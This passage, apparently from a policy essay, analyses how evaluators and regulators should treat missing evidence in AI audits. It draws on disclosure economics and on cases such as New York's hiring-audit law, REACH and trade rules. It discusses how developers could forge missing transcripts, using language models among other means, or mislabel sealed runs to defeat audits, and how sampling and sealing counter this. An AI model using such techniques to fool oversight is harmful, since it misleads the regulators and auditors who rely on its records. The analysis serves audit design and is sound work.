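| The developer must test and disclose | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

Under a duty to test, the evaluator counts a missing result as a failure even if the developer never ran the test, so the developer no longer benefits from not knowing the result. A regulator that wants to punish missing results should therefore require the test as well as the disclosure.

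Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was less worried about discouraging tests. Shavell concludes that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. The paper distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is sold from information that only reveals that value early. A test that only lets one seller get a better price adds nothing for society. If a test lets the developer repair faults and raise its system's expected quality from 0.5 to 0.6, the developer will run it even when it has to publish the result, because 0.6 minus the test's cost of 0.05 is still more than 0.5.

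That conclusion is less convincing for AI safety. Much of the benefit of a safety test goes to people an unsafe system would have harmed, and the developer's score or sale price may not reflect it. So a test can be worth running even if it is a poor investment for the developer.

Developers also tend to have some idea of how a test will turn out. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if owners know more than buyers before investigating. If developers can predict their results exactly and must disclose any test results, a test that costs 0.05 works like the disclosure cost in the earlier model. The worst 10% of developers avoid the test, so it is missing for the systems that most need it.

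A rule that requires developers to test should also specify the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to produce, and that raising the standard for certification could help. A developer who can choose the test might prefer to report "passed" rather than a failure rate that people could compare with a rival's.

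The evaluator should also choose which records to read. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a rule asks for any five test reports and the developer has run 50 tests, the developer will hand over the best five, and nothing the rule requires will be missing.

### Who should carry the burden

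Joel Sobel (1985), Hyun Song Shin (1994), and Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (1997) used economic models to examine who should have to produce evidence. In Hay and Spier's model, the answer depends on what the evidence costs each side and which side is more likely to be right.

Suppose an outsider alleges that an agent deleted a customer's files. Both sides know the truth, and whichever is right can prove it. Proof would cost the developer $10,000 and the outsider $60,000. If the outsider has the burden, it pays for proof only when the agent did delete the files. If the developer has the burden, it pays only when the agent didn't. With a 10% chance that the allegation is true, the expected costs are

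- outsider has the burden: 10% × $60,000 = $6,000
- developer has the burden: 90% × $10,000 = $9,000

Putting the burden of proof on the outsider is cheaper, even though the outsider's evidence costs six times as much as the developer's. Putting it on the developer becomes cheaper once the chance that the allegation is true rises above one in seven.

The example assumes that the outsider can get the evidence for a price. If the developer holds the only log and won't share it, the outsider can't prove even a true claim. Cen and colleagues found that claims about AI often fail before trial for this reason. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) therefore proposes that, after an initial showing by the copyright owner, a developer should have to prove that its model's training history is clean. American patent law already has a similar rule. Once a patent owner makes a threshold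 showing that a product came from a patented manufacturing process, the accused company has to prove that it used a different one.

Shin's work concerns who holds the information. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, the developer has a 90% chance of holding a record that proves it. If it is unsafe, an outsider has a 20% chance of holding proof of that. Both sides will be silent 10% of the time when the system is safe, because the developer has no record, and 80% of the time when it is unsafe, because the outsider has no proof. If neither side produces proof, the probability that the system is unsafe is therefore about 89%. The evaluator should rule against the better-informed side here because its silence is more surprising.

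Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They observe that providers have considerable room for evasion when the regulator has to prove non-compliance. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the evidence about its system. The regulator sets the terms so that only compliant providers expect to recover the fee.

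For example, suppose the fee is $1 million and the licence is worth $3 million if a system passes a test, but nothing if it fails or the result is missing. A compliant system passes 95% of the time, so its provider expects $2.85 million and enters. A non-compliant system passes 20% of the time, so its provider expects $0.6 million and stays out. If accidents destroy 10% of results, the compliant provider still expects about $2.6 million, which is more than the fee, so it accepts the strict treatment of missing evidence.

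This approach requires providers to know roughly how their systems will perform and to be able to withstand an unlucky result. It also works less well for checklists. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can attract every compliant provider and deter every non-compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and the set of non-compliant systems is mathematically closed.

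Suppose a rule requires leaks and wrongful deletions each to occur in less than 5% of tasks. One model leaks data in 8% of tasks and never wrongly deletes files, while another wrongly deletes files in 8% of tasks and never leaks data. Both models break the rule, but a provider that sends half its tasks to each has a 4% rate for both errors and passes. The regulator can't exclude this provider without also excluding one whose single model has the same two rates. A limit on the combined rate would avoid the problem, because the mixture's combined rate is still 8%. But a regulator may have good reasons for separate limits, for instance if leaks are much harder to fix.

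### When a missing record is worth faking

The models of voluntary disclosure assume that developers can hide evidence but can't invent it. In practice, developers can also forge missing records, and a harsh rule for missing records makes forgery more attractive.

Let V be the value of approval, S the value of what the developer gets if it admits the gap, k the cost of making a fake, F the penalty for faking, and d the chance that someone detects it. A fake that escapes detection wins approval, and one that doesn't wins nothing. Faking pays if

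(1 − d) × V − d × F − k > S

or, rearranged, if

d < (V − k − S) / (V + F)

Suppose approval is worth $10 million, a fake costs $1 million to make, and the penalty for faking is $20 million. The detection rate needed to deter forgery then depends on how the evaluator treats an admitted gap:

| Treatment of an admitted gap | Value to the developer | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator ignores it | $10 million | None |
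| The evaluator strikes only the claims that depended on it | $6 million | 10% |
| The evaluator fails the system | $0 | 30% |
| The evaluator fails the system and fines the developer $3 million | −$3 million | 40% |

Failing the system instead of striking claims triples the rate at which the evaluator must detect fakes. A regulator could instead raise the penalty for faking. With an $80 million penalty, a 10% detection rate would be enough even under the absence-as-failure rule. But a small company can't pay an enormous fine, and courts may hesitate to impose one. Faking may also be getting easier, since a language model can write a plausible transcript in seconds.

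Random checks can detect forgery fairly often if many transcripts are missing. Suppose a developer loses 1,000 of its 10,000 transcripts and forges replacements for all of them. An inspector compares randomly chosen transcripts with an outside record, such as a mail gateway's log, and recognises half of the fakes examined. Each check has a 5% chance of exposing the forgery, so seven checks have about a 30% chance, which is just enough to deter it.

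If only one transcript is missing, the same seven checks would catch a forged replacement about 0.04% of the time. The developer is then better off forging it, unless admitting the gap would do them less harm than the trouble of forging one transcript. A rule that fails a whole system over a single lost file is therefore especially likely to produce forged files, and sampling will almost never expose them. For small gaps, the evaluator should either keep the consequences of disclosure small or make forgery harder.

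Sealing each transcript as soon as a run ends would help, because a developer who wanted to forge one would have to do so before knowing which ones an evaluator would want. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to outsourced training by combining sealed records with selective replay. An auditor repeats parts of the training, chosen partly from measurements taken during the run, and compares the results. This saves money, but a developer that can predict which parts will be repeated could put its false entries in the others, so some checks should be random.

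Detection deters only developers that expect it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that first announces how intensively it will inspect, after which an AI operator decides how thoroughly to remove data from a model. An evaluator of transcripts could likewise announce how many it will check without revealing which ones.

Seals and samples also can't correct a false judgement about what a record shows. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which models how companies could show that their AI systems meet a standard, identifies an attack that it can't counter statistically, in which a company corrupts the evidence at its source by controlling how people judge the sealed outcomes. If the developer's staff decide which runs count as violations, they can seal a complete, unaltered set of transcripts and still label every breach as harmless.

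## What happened where missing records were penalised or excused

When disclosure is voluntary, everyone will disclose only if people treat silence as bad news and those with something to hide expect them to. Experiments and older regulations provide some evidence on whether people behave this way, and on what companies do when a rule punishes or excuses a missing record.

### How people interpret silence

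*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. One participant, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second, the receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so a sender was in much the same position as a developer deciding whether to disclose a test result.

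Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. If disclosure had unravelled as it did with the five developers' scores, receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw nothing. If senders hide every 1 and 2, the best guess after silence is 1.5, but if receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

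The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback about the hidden numbers. This is worrying for AI audits, because an evaluator seldom finds out what a missing log contained. Professional evaluators are probably more suspicious than participants in an experiment, but they may suspect the wrong gaps if nobody tells them which ones were innocent. The game didn't test how well people tell innocent gaps from deliberate ones, because every sender had a number and could choose to report it.

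Shoppers make a similar mistake. American food companies could choose whether to put nutrition labels on most products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made labels compulsory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. Every low-fat dressing already had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. Once labels were required, sales of the high-fat dressings fell significantly.

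If shoppers had already assumed that an unlabelled bottle was full of fat, the new labels would have told them little and sales should hardly have changed. The fall in sales is therefore good evidence that a duty to disclose can add information even where voluntary disclosure is working fairly well. A before-and-after comparison can't completely rule out other causes, such as changing tastes. Measuring the fat in a salad dressing is also cheap and uncontroversial, unlike measuring the safety of an AI system.

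### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software every year for racial and gender bias, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

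Whether an employer has to publish anything depends on how it uses the tool. The law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

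In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents about five months after the law took effect. They searched as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and asking employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants, including 11 with both.

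It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law, but a missing report could have several explanations:

| Why the students found no document | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it was wrong |
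| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the result private | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not by leaving the notice off its website |
| It posted the document somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the summary must be easy to find |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed.

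The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who audit hiring tools said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold for some group. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

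This is good evidence that employers select what they publish, but the contrast is less stark than it looks. The 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports, about 30 each, and a tool needs only one low ratio to fall below the threshold. The nine low ratios could have come from one bad tool or from nine different tools. Employers also omitted a fifth of the ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, and most of those omissions concerned Indigenous people. The city's rules allow this because small samples are unreliable, but as a result audits are most likely to leave out the least-studied applicants.

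An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to disclose it. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), fines for repeat violations range from $500 to $1,500, and each day of using a tool unlawfully is a separate violation. At the highest rate, fines for using one tool for a year would total $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and the audit would be evidence for the plaintiff.

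### What the enforcement reviews found

The number of published audits later increased. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits as of early November 2024, after collecting every one they could. The increase could mean that more employers were complying, that more were using these tools, or that researchers had become better at finding the reports. It is hard to tell without a list of covered employers.

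The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and received very few. Applicants who never receive a notice may not know that software was involved, so they may not realise they have grounds to complain. The complaint system was also faulty. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), when auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the responsible department.

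The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. So the city often missed problems even when an employer had supplied a record. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department admitted it lacked technical expertise but did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office.

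The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

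More inspectors should help, but they won't solve the problem of employers that quietly decide the law doesn't apply to them. A simpler remedy would be to require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims to be exempt, why. Failing to file the statement would then be a violation in itself, and an investigator could disprove a false one. Employers with no such software would have to file a short form, which seems a small burden.

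A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 does not require bias audits, but it lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider anti-bias testing when they assess a discrimination claim, as Cunningham and Witt explain. An employer can therefore benefit from having tested its software, but is not penalised for having no test. This gives employers some reason to keep favourable results, though they may still prefer to avoid tests that could reveal bias.

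### Scoring silence as zero

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the companies behind major AI models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data or the energy they used. A company that discloses nothing about an indicator gets no credit for it.

Scoring missing information as zero is easier to defend here than most rules that treat missing evidence as failure, because the index measures disclosure. A company that says nothing about its energy use has failed to be transparent about it, even if it used very little. The zero becomes misleading only when someone interprets the score as a measure of safety, since a company that describes weak safeguards in detail could outscore one that keeps excellent safeguards secret.

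The average score rose sharply in the second edition and then fell almost as far, but the researchers had also changed how they worked:

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | Original | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six | Revised | 41 | 95 |

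Much of the improvement in 2024 came from asking companies for information. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that appeared in both of the first two editions disclosed something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Others stated that they had used no human labour to create training data, a kind of negative statement that New York's law does not require. Without it, an outsider could not have told whether a company had used no such workers or preferred not to discuss them.

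Companies responded very differently. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between the first two editions, while OpenAI gained one. Both faced the same indicators and publicity, so the effect of a public score seems to depend on how much a company cares about it. AI21 sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do took the top three places in 2025. Their customers may read these reports before buying, but people choosing a chatbot probably don't.

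The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, but that doesn't explain why individual companies' scores fell. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Mistral lost 37 points and OpenAI 14. Amazon lost only two. These falls reflect both stricter indicators and real changes in what the companies disclosed.

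The clearest evidence that a company has become less transparent is that it stops publishing facts it used to publish. In 2024 AI21 disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it did not, though it was still one of the three highest scorers. Tracking a fixed set of such facts would measure change better than comparing total scores, and the index could do this alongside its new indicators.

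A low score may also partly reflect a company's unwillingness to fill in the form. The three lowest scorers in 2025, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, were all among the six companies for which researchers had to gather the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. They may be more open in general, but they also had a chance to point out disclosures that an outsider would have missed.

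Other assessments treat missing information differently. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies using public information and the companies' survey answers, so they have more room to judge what a missing answer means. The AI Agent Index records what its researchers could find about 30 AI agents without grading them. Leaving gaps unscored is less likely to mislead readers, but it also puts less pressure on developers because nobody can publish a ranking.

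### No data, no market

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, treats missing data as a failure to comply. Under a provision headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year generally can't sell it without registering it. The registration file must describe the chemical's properties and hazards, and the requirements increase with the quantity sold. The European Chemicals Agency doesn't have to show that an unregistered chemical is dangerous.

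The rule led companies to register more than 21,000 substances by the last of three deadlines for existing chemicals, in 2018. But many of the files were poor. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened the files for more than 1,800 chemicals sold in the largest quantities and reported in 2015 that 58% failed at least one requirement. Most of the others needed closer examination to determine whether they complied. The European agency found important gaps in about three-quarters of the detailed checks it completed in 2018. The share across all files is probably lower, because the agency tends to check files it already suspects.

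This was largely due to how companies obtained a registration number. The agency first checked that a file was complete, and the law expressly excludes the quality of the data from this check. A company could fill a required field with an old study, a comparison with a similar chemical or an argument that testing was unnecessary. Some of these substitutes were scientifically sound and avoided needless animal experiments, but others served only to complete the file. If the agency later found the data inadequate, it asked for more, and the company could usually keep selling the chemical while it prepared an answer.

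In practice, the rule was closer to "no file, no market". Companies had a strong reason to submit a file but much less reason to make it good. The agency began checking parts of new files by hand in 2016, and the EU later raised the minimum share of files the agency must examine in detail from 5% to 20%. AI developers could similarly meet a reporting requirement with a test report that nobody reads before a release. A regulator that can't review every report properly might do better to require fewer of them.

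Some companies may have left the market instead of registering. The agency had prepared for up to 60,000 registrations by the 2018 deadline and received about 33,000. The forecast could have been too high, and some producers may have cut their output below one tonne, so the gap doesn't prove that companies abandoned thousands of useful chemicals. A regulator should still try to count the firms that never apply, because officials who examine only the files they receive can mistake those firms' absence for success.

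The burden is also proportionally heavier for small producers. Suppose the studies for a chemical cost €50,000. Spread over one year's sales, that is €50 per tonne for a company that sells 1,000 tonnes and €5,000 per tonne for one that sells ten. REACH reduces this difference by requiring less information about chemicals sold in small quantities, charging small firms lower fees and making companies share data from animal tests. AI regulators could similarly require companies to share test data if they build products on the same model and use it in similar ways.

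### Adverse facts in American trade cases

A rule lets American trade officials replace a missing fact with an unfavourable one. When the Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign company is "dumping" goods in the United States, meaning selling them at less than fair value, it sends the company a long questionnaire about its prices and costs. The duty on the company's products rises with the gap between the fair price and the American price.

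If information is missing, the department first decides whether it needs to fill the gap with other available facts. It then decides whether the company cooperated "to the best of its ability". If so, officials look for a reasonable substitute. If not, they may choose a substitute that counts against the company, which is called adverse facts available.

In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a company must make its maximum effort to cooperate, and that careless record-keeping is no excuse. The department therefore needs no proof of intent, unlike a judge applying the federal rule on lost electronic records. Since 2015 the law has also not required the department to estimate what the duty would have been if the company had cooperated. The rule therefore serves to encourage answers rather than seriously attempting to infer the missing price.

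The effect on duties can be very large. Lindsey (1999), a critic of the antidumping law at the Cato Institute, examined 141 findings of dumping from the late 1990s. The average margin was about 96% in the 36 cases where officials relied on facts available, and about 27% in the other 105. Some of the difference may be because companies that had dumped heavily were less likely to answer. But the substitute figure often came from the complaint filed by the company's American competitors, who had an incentive to allege a high one.

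The US Commerce Department presumes that the Chinese government controls an exporter unless the exporter proves otherwise. In the department's investigation of Chinese bedroom furniture, which ended in 2004, companies that proved their independence but were not examined individually received a duty of about 7%. Companies that did not prove it faced a duty of 198%, which would put most sellers out of the American market. An independent workshop that couldn't complete the paperwork would have paid the same rate as a state-controlled factory that refused to.

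The law requires officials to consider the difficulties of small companies and offer them practical help. This is sensible, but a small exporter may still lack staff who can reconstruct its costs in the required form and in English. A similar problem could arise if an AI regulator adopted a critic's worst allegation whenever a developer failed to rebut it. The threat would encourage developers to keep records, but the resulting score would depend more on the allegation than on the system.

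AI regulators could usefully borrow the distinction between filling a gap in the record and penalising the party that left it. An evaluator could use the best available substitute for a log that a developer lost despite reasonable precautions, and assume the missing log was unfavourable only if the developer had been careless or uncooperative. The developer would have to show what precautions it took, which is usually easier than showing what a lost log contained.

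### How companies respond

Companies have responded to rules about missing records in several ways, but there is much less evidence from AI than from other industries.

| Response | Evidence outside AI | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosure | Chemical registrations; labels on high-fat dressings | New disclosures in the 2024 transparency index |
| Low-quality filler | Chemical files with inadequate data | Some weak audit reports under New York's law |
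| Invented records | Altered audit papers; false pollution reports | Predicted as a response to stricter disclosure rules |
| Withdrawal | Likely in chemicals and trade, but hard to count | One employer stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs |
| A heavier load on small firms | Fixed costs of testing and questionnaires | Mostly predicted |

None of the New York City audit reports that Wright and colleagues found had enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Some employers posted the same report as their software vendor did. The city lets employers pool their data for an audit, but the researchers argued that each employer should still have published its own report. Since the law has been weakly enforced, these reports are evidence that records can be poor even without a severe penalty.

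The best evidence about invented records comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit regular audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. The plants had submitted the required reports, but the reports were often false.

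The researchers then ran an experiment in which some plants received a randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of these auditors' readings. The auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants reduced pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much each one helped. It is still strong evidence that a regulator can reduce false reporting while still requiring records. An AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way and have a second team repeat a random selection of tests.

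Whether withdrawing a product does harm depends on what replaces it. The employer that stopped using hiring software in New York presumably relied more on human judgement. No law requires it to disclose how biased its human reviewers are, so applicants can't tell whether they are better off.

The transparency index is slight evidence that smaller companies can afford to disclose. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google, Amazon and Meta, yet both outscored all three in 2025. But describing existing practices costs much less than commissioning new safety tests or storing every transcript for years. A small developer that can complete a questionnaire may still be unable to pay for an audit, so a regulator that requires expensive evidence should also consider who will pay for it.
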